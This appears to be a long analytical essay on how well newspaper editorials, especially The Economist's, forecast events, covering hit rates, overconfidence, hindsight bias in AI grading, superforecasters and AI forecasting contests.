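| Matthew Yglesias, for 2025 | 50 | Written for grading | Himself | 80% for each | 68% or 70% | Yglesias |
| Futurists and other commentators | Varies | Collected afterwards | Dan Luu | Mostly no | 3% to 100% | Luu |

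The hit rates in the last few rows are hard to compare because the forecasts differed in difficulty. Caplan, who has the highest rate, chose forecasts that were very likely to succeed, while Kaku, who has the lowest, was trying to describe the technology of the next century. Harford notes that it is easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030.

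Scores also depend on how the forecasts were collected. Someone who writes a list for later grading can choose events with clear outcomes and give each a deadline. With old leaders, the grader has to pick out the forecasts. That could lower the score if the grader includes rhetorical exaggerations, or raise it if the grader includes safe remarks that the writer would never have put on a list. Of the groups in the table, only the columnists in the Hamilton students' study both share this problem with The Economist's leader writers and write in the same form.

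Forecasters who grade themselves are tempted to be lenient, and the State of AI Report's verdicts suggest that its authors sometimes were. But some self-graders report unflattering results. Yglesias reported evidence of his own overconfidence, and The Economist's editors admitted before the year was over that they had been wrong about oil. GPT-5.5 has no reputation to protect, but The Economist's journalists decided how to use it and what to publish.

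Records with probabilities avoid some of these problems, because a grader can check their calibration. Researchers did this for about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although forecasts on some important subjects were systematically biased. The Financial Times's 90% may depend on having chosen easy questions, but this result does not.

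The other remedy is to compare forecasts of the same event. Vox and the Financial Times both forecast whether Trump and Elon Musk would stay friends in 2025. The Financial Times said they would not fall out. Vox's writers gave the friendship a 40% chance of lasting, so their forecast was closer when the two men quarrelled. One event is almost no evidence of who forecasts better, but a few hundred shared ones, with the same deadlines and the same grader, would allow a fair ranking of newspapers.

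Until somebody collects more data, the comparison supports only a modest conclusion about The Economist. A hit rate of about half is ordinary for forecasts that a grader finds in opinion writing, at least judging by a dozen American columnists. The Financial Times's 90% and Kurzweil's 7% don't show that The Economist did unusually badly or well.

Comparisons within a single record are safer, because the grader and the rules stay the same. Yglesias got only four of his ten forecasts about foreign elections right, but at least 30 of the other 40, so he can learn more about his weaknesses from his own results than from Vox's score. For the same reason, the difference between the hit rates of The Economist's bold and cautious forecasts is probably more informative than the difference between its overall hit rate and anyone else's, if GPT-5.5 graded both kinds equally well.

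## Why do bolder forecasts fail more often?

Bold forecasts concern less likely events, so they would come true less often than cautious ones even if the same skilled writer made both. The lower hit rate that The Economist reported for them is therefore not by itself evidence of bad judgement. Overconfidence and a wish for attention may have lowered the rate further. Some of the difference could also have come from the grading, if knowledge of the outcomes affected the boldness ratings.

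### Equal skill, unequal hit rates

Suppose a leader writer hears that a prime minister's allies are quietly looking for a successor, and that such rumours are four times as likely when the prime minister is about to fall as when the job is safe. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the writer's new estimate:

new odds = consensus odds × strength of the evidence

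The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The strength of the evidence is four here.

Suppose a writer has information that multiplies the odds of the prime minister falling by four. If the consensus gave a 40% chance, the odds were 40 to 60, or 0.67, and they rise to 2.67, which is a probability of 73%. If the consensus gave only a 10% chance, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. Over many such cases, the forecast that the prime minister will fall comes true 73% of the time when the consensus was 40% and 31% of the time when it was 10%, even though the writer's information is equally good in both.

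Betting returns measure the value of a bolder forecast better than its hit rate does. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that match the consensus and takes no cut. A winning $1 bet on an event with a 40% consensus probability pays $2.50, and a hundred such bets return about $182 on average, a profit of 82%. At a consensus probability of 10%, a winning $1 bet pays $10, so a hundred bets return about $308 on average, a profit of 208%, even though more than two-thirds of them lose.

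| Consensus chance | Chance after evidence of strength 4 | Expected profit on a $1 bet | Strength of evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | $0.43 | none |
| 40% | 73% | $0.82 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 57% | $1.29 | 3 |
| 10% | 31% | $2.08 | 9 |
| 5% | 17% | $2.48 | 19 |

Profit per dollar is only one measure, though. Long shots lose often, so a sensible gambler stakes less on each. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, the gambler would stake 55% of their money on the 40% event and 23% on the 10% event. Their money would typically grow by about 25% a bet on the first kind and 18% on the second. A bold forecast is therefore sometimes, but not always, worth more than a mild one backed by the same evidence.

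The last column of the table shows what a writer can honestly claim. Someone who thinks the prime minister has a 31% chance of falling should write that the danger is three times what most people think, not that the government will fall. This would be an excellent forecast, but a grader who marks forecasts only right or wrong would struggle to credit it. To make a 10% event more likely than not, the writer would need evidence that is more than nine times as likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't. Leader writers probably seldom have evidence that strong about something that well-informed people dismiss.

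If writers say "will" only when they correctly judge an event more likely than not, more than half of their forecasts should come true, whether bold or mild. The Economist's overall hit rate was about 50%, and its boldest forecasts did worse than the rest, so fewer than half of the boldest came true. If the grading was sound, the writers either presented events they thought unlikely as likely or overrated their evidence.

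### Overrating the evidence

Overconfidence affects bold forecasts more than mild ones. Suppose that a writer's evidence should double the odds of an event, but the writer multiplies them by 12. If the consensus puts the event at 40%, the writer believes the chance is 89% when it is really 57%, and the forecast will still usually come true. If the consensus is 10%, the writer believes the chance is 57% when it is really 18%. A more careful writer would not have made the second forecast, so the bold forecasts in an archive come disproportionately from occasions when the writer was overconfident.

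The business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang made a similar argument about people. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the information seldom predict them. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, and are therefore more likely to have a spectacular success.

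Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, tested this in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, using forecasts of interest rates and inflation from mid-2002 to mid-2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and measured how often each economist had made a similarly extreme forecast when such an outcome occurred. Economists who did so more often tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

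The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes was also the worst forecaster, Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. This analyst got six extreme outcomes right but missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual figures in the last period after correctly predicting high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

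An unnamed critic on the investing blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data was too little, and that the correlation follows almost automatically from how the professors measured success. Both objections have some merit. For example, someone who forecast high inflation every quarter, for whatever reason, would catch every upward surprise and have large errors the rest of the time. But this also supports the practical lesson that a count of correct bold forecasts means little without a count of the wrong ones. The short period is a more serious problem, because one turn in interest rates could have decided who did well.

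The 20% threshold is also lower than it sounds. If economists expect inflation of 2%, an outcome of 2.5% counts as extreme. Many of these "extreme" forecasts were therefore probably closer to what The Economist's editors call moderate dissent than to outlandish claims.

Overconfidence also grows with how far ahead people forecast. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), the economist Marco Del Negro compared the probabilities that professional forecasters gave for growth and inflation with what happened between 1982 and 2022. When forecasting less than a year ahead, they were underconfident, allowing for larger errors than they made, but they became more overconfident further ahead.

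Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, found a similar pattern in average forecasts of growth, inflation, consumption and investment across 89 countries. Unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, whether they were for a few months or ten years ahead. This tendency grew with the forecast's distance, and was more than twice as strong for forecasts six to ten years ahead as for those five years ahead.

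The forecasts in Halperin and Mazlish's study were extreme compared with a country's usual forecasts, which is different from disagreeing with the consensus. Still, leader writers may make their boldest claims about the distant future. If so, bold forecasts fail more often partly because they look further ahead, and an auditor should compare bold and cautious forecasts with similar deadlines.

### The reward for standing out

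Economists may also publish bold forecasts that they don't fully believe, because being the only person to get something right brings more attention than being one of many. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information and know the true probabilities. In the model, some clients follow the forecasters' accuracy closely, but occasional clients go to whoever did best last time.

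A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens if only the occasional clients matter. Suppose 50 economists agree that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being 4%, and that those who are right share the business equally. If they all say 2%, each can expect 1.2% of the business (60% divided by 50). One who switches to 4% can expect 10%. Others will follow until no one gains by switching, which happens when 30 say 2%, 15 say zero and five say 4%. Each can then expect 2% of the business. The five who forecast 4% will be wrong nine times out of ten, although they know as much as the others.

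Laster and colleagues compared the model with 20 years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, an American survey. The average forecast was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. How far they strayed varied by industry, which fits the model if publicity is worth more in some industries than in others. The researchers didn't observe anyone's motives, and economists in different industries might sincerely disagree. But forecasters who only wanted to be accurate could have done better by copying the average.

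The forecasts in Denrell and Fang's study may have had this problem too. They came from a Wall Street Journal survey, and the newspaper ranked the economists and wrote about the winner, which is the sort of reward that Laster and his colleagues had in mind. Some of what looks like poor judgement in the study could therefore be a sensible attempt to get publicity. Denrell, however, said that he and Fang chose the survey partly because its economists, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to exaggerate.

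Reputation also seems to matter. Using a Business Week survey, Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economists made more radical forecasts as they became older and better established, and that their accuracy got significantly worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia repeated the test on its own survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), and the results contradicted his. The paper's explanation is a difference in how the two surveys worked, most likely anonymity. Business Week printed the economists' names beside their forecasts, but the Philadelphia survey doesn't, so its forecasters have less reason to show off.

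If that explanation is right, the writers of unsigned leaders should be less tempted than columnists. But their editors still have to sell copies, and "Drowning in oil" made a better cover than "Oil may stay fairly cheap" would have. Some publishers are open about the appeal of bold forecasts. The Danish bank Saxo publishes a yearly list of "Outrageous Predictions". Its editor, Simonsen, writes in *When truth is stranger than fiction* that the predictions are "never about being right", then goes through the ones that came close to the truth, such as gold at $3,000 an ounce.

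### Is moderate dissent a good bet?

The Economist's editors say that their record is good when they are "moderately out-of-consensus". Research on economic forecasts gives one reason to believe them. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts. Both can happen because forecasters have different information. Each overreacts to the news they have, but most haven't heard any given piece of news, so the average moves too little. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports the same pattern for other economic statistics, for the euro area and for people who aren't professional forecasters.

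Suppose all the available news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, but the average forecast rises only to 2.5%. A writer who talks to several forecasters and predicts 3% is moderately out of consensus and right, while one who hears a single alarming story and predicts 5% is further out and wrong. This would produce the pattern the editors describe.

Whether a dissenting writer should expect more or less change than the consensus depends, though, on the forecast's deadline. Halperin and Mazlish found that average forecasts underreact to news only when they look a year ahead or less. At two years or more they overreact, so a writer who expects less change than everyone else is more likely to be right. Neither finding helps much with forecasting wars or elections.

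Other evidence is less encouraging for dissenters. The average forecast in the Blue Chip survey beat almost every forecaster in it, and Denrell reports that the most accurate economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey were those whose forecasts were closest to the consensus. Leader writers have an advantage over these economists, who must give a number every time. A newspaper can stay silent when it has nothing to add and dissent only when it has a good reason. The audit could have shown how well its writers use that freedom, if it measured the consensus accurately.

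### When the grader knows the outcome

People tend to judge how sensible a forecast was by how it turned out. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) quotes a Latin epigram of 1607 in which a man is declared wise when his foolish plan succeeds, while Cato is declared a fool when his prudent plan fails. In Denrell's modern example, the people who thought Elvis Presley and the Beatles were unlikely to succeed now look ridiculous, but the evidence at the time probably supported them.

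GPT-5.5 could make the same mistake when rating boldness, since hindsight leakage affects models even when they have instructions to ignore later events. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts departed from the consensus by exactly the same amount and half came true. If the model calls 60% of the failures outlandish but only 40% of the successes, the results look like this:

| Model's label | Came true | Failed | Hit rate |
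|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Outlandish | 200 | 300 | 40% |

The moderate forecasts appear to do 20 percentage points better, although the two groups were equally bold. Even a slight bias, with 55% of failures and 45% of successes labelled outlandish, would create a ten-point gap.

The Economist's warning of $5 oil was close to the consensus of early 1999, but it looks outlandish now, so a grader working from memory might classify it as a bold failure. A few hundred such errors among 7,000 editorials could account for much of the link between boldness and failure, depending on how many forecasts counted as bold.

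Hindsight could also have the opposite effect and make the gap look smaller than it was. Journalists praised the people who foresaw the financial crisis of 2007-08 largely because so few had done so. A model trained on their articles may have learned to call such forecasts bold, while treating forgotten forecasts that failed in the same years as routine. That would raise the hit rate of bold forecasts. It is hard to guess which bias is stronger, so an auditor would have to measure them.

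### Rating boldness from sources of the time

An auditor can avoid most of this problem by taking the consensus from records made before the outcome. Many such records exist for economic forecasts. *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting* lists the Livingston Survey, which began in 1946, the Survey of Professional Forecasters (1968) and Blue Chip Economic Indicators (1976), along with international surveys covering dozens of countries. In an article quoted by the blog The Unassuming Economist, The Economist's journalists also described a database that the newspaper had kept for 20 years, with 100,000 forecasts by banks and consultancies of GDP growth in 15 rich countries.

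For a forecast that contains a number, a simple measure would be:

boldness = distance from the average forecast ÷ typical spread among forecasters

If economists expect growth of 2% on average and typically differ from that by half a point, an editorial that forecasts 1.5% has a boldness of one, while an editorial that forecasts a 1% contraction has a boldness of six. Dividing by this spread matters because a one-point disagreement about Swiss inflation is much bolder than one about Venezuelan inflation.

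Futures and options prices can serve the same purpose for commodities, currencies and interest rates, as can bookmakers' odds for many elections. Opinion polls are useful too, but they measure a party's support, from which the auditor has to estimate its chance of winning. Where two sources disagree, as traders and bank analysts did about oil in April 2026, the auditor needs a rule chosen in advance, such as always using the market price.

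Many political forecasts have no number to compare with. For these, people could estimate what informed opinion was by reading a selection of other newspapers' articles from the month before the editorial appeared. These readers would probably remember how the biggest stories turned out, so the auditor should drop the forecasts they recognise, or at least report them separately.

The auditor could also measure the model's bias directly by having GPT-5.5 rate the boldness of forecasts that are not yet due, then rate them again once the outcomes are known and included in the request. If the second ratings are closer to "outlandish" for the failures and closer to "moderate" for the successes, the size of the shift shows how far to distrust the original ratings. A quicker test would be to have an older model whose training ended in 2023, for example, rate forecasts from that year about 2024 and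 2025, and to compare its ratings with GPT-5.5's.

A sample of 200 moderate and 200 outlandish forecasts would be enough to confirm or rule out a gap of 20 percentage points between their hit rates, but not a gap of five. If the forecasts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points either way.

With the consensus recorded as a probability, the auditor could also reverse Bayes' rule to estimate how much the writers knew:

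strength of evidence = odds of coming true ÷ consensus odds

As an invented example, suppose the consensus gave the moderate forecasts a 40% chance and 60% of them came true, while it gave the outlandish ones a 10% chance and 25% of them came true. The strength of evidence would be 2.25 for the moderate forecasts and 3 for the outlandish ones. The editors would be right that their moderate forecasts had the better record, but the outlandish ones would show more insight.

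### Grunberg's black swans

Grunberg's advice to the editors to cherish black swans has some merit. If a newspaper correctly predicts a hundred cabinet reshuffles but misses a war, its hit rate is high even though it failed its readers on the subject that mattered most.

A recent study of financial forecasts supports his worry. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 annual outlooks by 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the IMF, and a second researcher graded each one independently. Only 16% of the outlooks named the event that later moved markets. Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, runs a firm that sells geopolitical advice and so has an interest in finding that competitors forecast poorly, but strict marking alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

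The best reply to Grunberg is that judging forecasters by the surprises they caught rewards those who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster used all the available information. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large error, since about two-thirds of the outcomes lay between −1 and 1. A third forecaster had none of this information and always forecast zero.

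| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always says zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist was the worst of the three forecasters, with errors almost four times the perfect forecaster's. But the extremist did best among the highest 5% of outcomes, so anyone who judged the forecasters only on those would have chosen the wrong one.

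This also happens outside simulations. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before an earthquake in L'Aquila that killed 309 people. The scientists were eventually cleared, but a seismologist who expects to be judged that way has an incentive to warn of an earthquake every week. Pundits are also tempted to raise alarms often, because people remember the ones that prove right and forget the rest. Mouynes gives the example of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting the war between America and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Jiang has made hundreds of other predictions, most of them wrong or unresolved. Denrell wonders whether a few correct predictions have also unduly impressed the admirers of Nassim Taleb, the writer who popularised the term "black swan".

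Lerch and his colleagues recommend sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said, which was known in advance, rather than by what happened. Mouynes's 16% starts from the events that moved markets, which goes against this advice and would let an institution raise its score by listing 50 risks every year. The Economist's comparison of bold and moderate forecasts follows the recommendation, provided that the boldness ratings don't depend on the outcomes.

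A weaker version of Grunberg's point holds. An auditor can give forecasts of wars and financial crashes more weight than forecasts of reshuffles, as long as the weights are set beforehand and apply to false alarms as well as hits. As with Finley's tornado warnings, such forecasts could still serve readers well even if few came true.

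## Should newspapers keep forecasting, and could they do it better?

The Economist's editors say they will keep forecasting, and even a sharp critic of the press's oil coverage thinks newspapers should. Readers would get more from the forecasts if each came with a probability, a deadline and the market's forecast. AI systems could help, because they now forecast short, precisely worded questions about as well as the best people do. But many claims in editorials are about what would happen if a government acted differently, and there is much less evidence that AI can forecast those well.

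### The case for carrying on

In their July leader about oil, the editors quoted a predecessor who said that The Economist sticks its neck out and so risks "having it chopped from time to time". Grunberg quotes them as adding that "the case for prediction is therefore like the case for free speech".

The usual case for free speech is that people find the truth by arguing, so even a wrong opinion is useful if it provokes somebody to refute it. Forecasts fit this argument better than most opinions do, because events can refute them. But somebody has to check, and newspapers seldom go back to their old forecasts. The Economist's editors did so in the audit they published. Still, the free-speech argument is only a reason not to stop newspapers from forecasting, which nobody has proposed, and it doesn't show that readers gain from the forecasts.

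Tofel argues that forecasts can harm readers. He thinks the press served its readers badly by repeating the banks' warnings of $150 oil. Qatar's energy minister, who gave the first prominent warning, was worried about attacks on his own country, and Tofel thinks journalists should have been careful not to give the number more credence because others repeated it. He also thinks the dramatic figure tempted them, although petrol rising from under $3 a gallon to over $4 was already a huge story. A reader who used to cover energy for the Wall Street Journal added that oil had never reached $150, and that its record was $147, set in July 2008. An editor who had looked that up might have asked for better evidence, even though records can be broken.

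Tofel, like The Economist's editors, accepts forecasting in newspapers, but he dislikes it in political coverage, where he thinks the stakes of an election matter more to readers than the likely winner. In business and sport, he says, readers mostly want a guide to what will happen, and the stories about $150 oil addressed the right question but gave the wrong answer. He adds that journalists should revisit their old stories, tell readers when earlier predictions failed, and give less space to experts who keep getting things wrong.

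### Forecasts and arguments

Editorials exist to argue, and a forecast is only part of the support for an argument, but a failed forecast can still do harm.

In October 2025 The Economist's editor-in-chief introduced a video titled "Were we wrong about Trump's tariffs?". Huntgeburth's *Why The Economist is always wrong about Trump's tariffs* quotes her as saying that many people, including the newspaper's own writers, had predicted serious trouble, but that nearly seven months later the American economy hadn't crashed.

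How much the absence of a crash should weaken the case against tariffs depends on how strongly that case implied one. Suppose a reader thinks tariffs are equally likely to do severe or mild damage. If severe damage would bring a 60% chance of a crash within seven months, and mild damage a 10% chance, then seven months without a crash should cut the reader's belief in severe damage from 50% to 31%. If severe damage would instead bring a 95% chance, that belief should fall to 5%. The absence of a crash should therefore weaken a writer's argument much more if the writer insisted that a crash must follow than if the writer called it a serious risk.

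Most arguments against tariffs don't depend on a crash, because tariffs can raise prices and reward lobbying while the economy keeps growing. Huntgeburth, an economics PhD student at SOAS University of London, thinks the failed warnings show that mainstream models ignore global structures and political motives. He may be right, but simpler explanations, such as slow damage, fit the absence of a crash equally well.

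A correct forecast doesn't prove the argument either. Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, accepts that someone who understands a system should be able to predict it over some reasonable period, but denies that someone who can predict it must understand it. Suppose a writer forecasts that a government will lose an election because voters dislike its foreign policy. If it loses because most of them are angry about rents, the grader will still mark the forecast correct, even though the writer still misunderstands the voters.

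Some forecasts fail because people act on them. If an editorial warns that a bank will collapse and the regulator then rescues it, a careless grader will count a useful warning as a miss. Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and editorial writers openly try to do so. Still, governments probably don't take a newspaper's advice often enough for this to excuse many of the misses.

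### Probabilities and deadlines

The easiest remedy is to give each forecast a probability and a deadline. If the April leader on oil had included the sentence "We think there is a 70% chance that Brent will end 2026 above $88", the editors would have had no reason to apologise in July.

In the 2024 edition of "The World Ahead", its annual issue about the coming year, The Economist contrasted the "ambiguous, carefully chosen words" of journalists and commentators with the numbers that other forecasters prefer. Its editorials still mostly express forecasts in words.

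Writing a precise forecast takes practice. Even Metaculus, a company that specialises in forecasting questions, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. A newspaper should expect to annul at least as large a share of its own forecasts, and should say so when it does, rather than quietly choosing the interpretation that suits it.

A probability isn't enough by itself, though. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people making decisions also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but the point applies to any forecaster. Leaders already consist mostly of reasons, so adding a probability and a date would take only one more sentence.

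Writers may also think differently when they have to give numbers. Harford reports that Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting needs an open mind. It is unclear whether the same would happen to The Economist's leader writers, who work for a newspaper with a cause, while people in a tournament gain nothing by defending a position.

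### A running record

Editors of The Economist's annual have admitted mistakes before. "About 2008: sorry," Daniel Franklin wrote in the edition for 2009, according to HuffPost. In the previous edition, its writers had failed to predict the financial crisis and had expected Hillary Clinton to be on her way to the White House. Twelve years later Franklin's successor, Tom Standage, wrote that the pandemic had invalidated most predictions for 2020, "including our own" (Burrell, 2020, *Eight lessons for journalists and publishers on predicting the future*).

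Such apologies are welcome, but they cover the failures that everyone noticed anyway, and readers can't work out a hit rate from them. The Financial Times does better by counting its misses each year and naming several of them, such as a light-hearted forecast that bitcoin would top $200,000 in 2025. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) does better still by letting readers download a file of every forecast and verdict.

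HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) is a much larger record. It lists 14,035 forecasts made since 2008 in 670 discussions on Hacker News, the site whose old comments Andrej Karpathy graded. By late November, 5,807 of the forecasts had come due and been graded, and 41% of those came true without qualification. A newspaper can keep the same kind of record for its leaders.

The site's front page also shows how a record of forecasts can mislead. It pairs recent news with users' earlier predictions, under the label "Predicted it". Two of these predictions were made only a week before they came true. On November 16th one user predicted that Jensen Huang would eventually return as Nvidia's chief executive, and on November 12th another predicted that Anthropic would probably go public that month. A third user wrote that bitcoin would crash in 2026, without saying how far, and got credit when it fell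 below $60,000. A newspaper's record should therefore include the date of each forecast and give the misses as much space as the hits.

Writers may also stick to safe subjects to protect their scores. The State of AI Report says it prefers calls that are "wrong in an informative way", but not every editor will be so tolerant of errors. A newspaper could record the consensus probability beside its own and score the difference, so that a safe forecast adds almost nothing to the score.

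The same record should also keep score on sources, as Tofel suggests. A newspaper could log every outside forecast it reports, with the name of the bank or expert, so reporters could check the log before quoting that source again. Mouynes graded 135 institutional outlooks with the help of one other researcher, so this doesn't need a large staff.

### Market prices

Quoting a market price, as the April leader on oil did, takes one clause and shows readers how bold a forecast is. A newspaper would add nothing by always deferring to the market, but when it disagrees, it should give the price and explain what traders have missed.

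Market prices can be wrong. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply to imply that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, would not raise interest rates any further. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the company's own forecasters barely changed their minds, and they were right. Good Judgment sells forecasts and chose the example, so the example shows only that markets sometimes overreact to dramatic news, as newspapers do.

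A bigger drawback is that markets cover only some of the subjects that leaders discuss. The blogger Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets offer a small range of general-interest questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he adds that some bettors exploit wording that doesn't match the common-sense meaning of a question, and mentions rare cases of people threatening journalists to suppress information that would lose them money. A newspaper that quotes market prices should therefore check the exact wording of the question and tell readers how much money has been bet. The Economist (2026) ran an article headlined "Prediction markets need better rules" in its July 25th issue, which suggests that its editors share some of these worries.

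### Superforecasters

After his study of political experts, Tetlock looked for people who forecast unusually well. He and Dan Gardner described them in a 2015 book, "Superforecasting". Good Judgment recruits such people and sells their forecasts, and The Economist has printed their probabilities for the coming year in "The World Ahead". The two organisations have also run an annual forecasting contest for readers. Good Judgment invited the 2023 winner, a legal professional named Zane Stucker, to join its team, as it had invited earlier winners.

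Printing superforecasters' numbers beside journalists' articles doesn't show which group forecasts better, because the two groups don't answer the same questions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, provides better evidence of the superforecasters' skill. On its index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford reports that superforecasters typically score 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8.

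Neither figure is a hit rate, so 68.9 isn't comparable with The Economist's 50%. Harford explains that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened. Superforecasters are clearly better than the public, but their forecasts are far from perfect.

Good Judgment also says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's decisions. In September 2025, for example, their forecast stayed at a 100% chance of a rate cut while the market's was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but such a small difference on one decision is very weak evidence, and a longer list of results would be more persuasive.

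Hiring superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That is reasonable for an annual issue but too slow for a weekly leader. Having journalists compete in forecasting contests would be a cheaper way to bring in some of the same discipline. In the autumn 2026 season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest with new questions every week, Metaculus (2026) set its users' combined forecast against Kiko Llaneras, a Spanish data journalist, and promised to add $2,500 to the prize pool if the users beat him. A few of The Economist's leader writers could enter on similar terms. The results of one season would depend a lot on luck, but several seasons would show whether any of them had a talent for forecasting.

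### AI as the forecaster

AI systems can also make forecasts, and in 2026 they caught up with the best human forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests.

In the summer season an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Economist reported the win in September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) also reports it. Metaculus's own forecasters had given an AI win only a 15% chance, according to Alexander. De Neufville reports that AI held five of the top ten places on August 20th, while the contest was still going, so the win was probably not just one system's luck. But a season has only about 50 questions, so the final order depends heavily on luck.

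A fairer test is the one that Metaculus runs between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams give probabilities for the same questions, and the score for each question is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A negative score means the professionals gave that outcome a higher probability than the bots did. The last column below converts each season's average score into an example where the bots had given the actual outcome a 50% chance.

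| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals' equivalent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. Any difference between them is probably small compared with the gap a year earlier, though the result doesn't prove that they are equal.

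The best individual people still had a slight edge. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, the top four were all people. People took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so an editor who averaged every available AI forecast would lose most of the benefit.

ForecastBench's results are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Harford reports that the best specialised systems scored 68.8 points, a tenth of a point less than the superforecasters, while general models without special tuning scored just over 61.

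The change was quick. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still ranked superforecasters ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. They quoted the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's forecast of one to two years, which looks much more accurate.

Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result, and some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly working alone and seldom updating their forecasts, while the AI systems are answering different questions now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that this becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost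 perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was shown.

These objections are much weaker against Metaculus's comparison. Its professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Since the spring and summer results, Good Judgment can no longer say, as it once did, that Metaculus's professionals have beaten AI "by a large margin" in every competition.

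### The questions in leaders

The questions in these contests have a date, a source that settles them and an answer within months. In the spring, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15th, and what American petrol would cost in April. Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no, and Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

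The first five headlines in the contents list of The Economist's July 25th issue, which appear to be the leaders, include "Lebanon has a chance to break free of Hizbullah" and "Donald Trump's Saudi deal risks nuclear proliferation". Neither has a date, and "has a chance" and "risks" are as hard to grade as "may". The second headline means that the deal makes proliferation more likely than it would otherwise be. An editor who asked an AI whether Saudi Arabia will have a nuclear weapon by 2040 would be grading a different claim.

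Testing that claim takes at least two conditional forecasts, one for a world with the deal and one for a world without it. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on such questions about a year ago, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are working on a new test.

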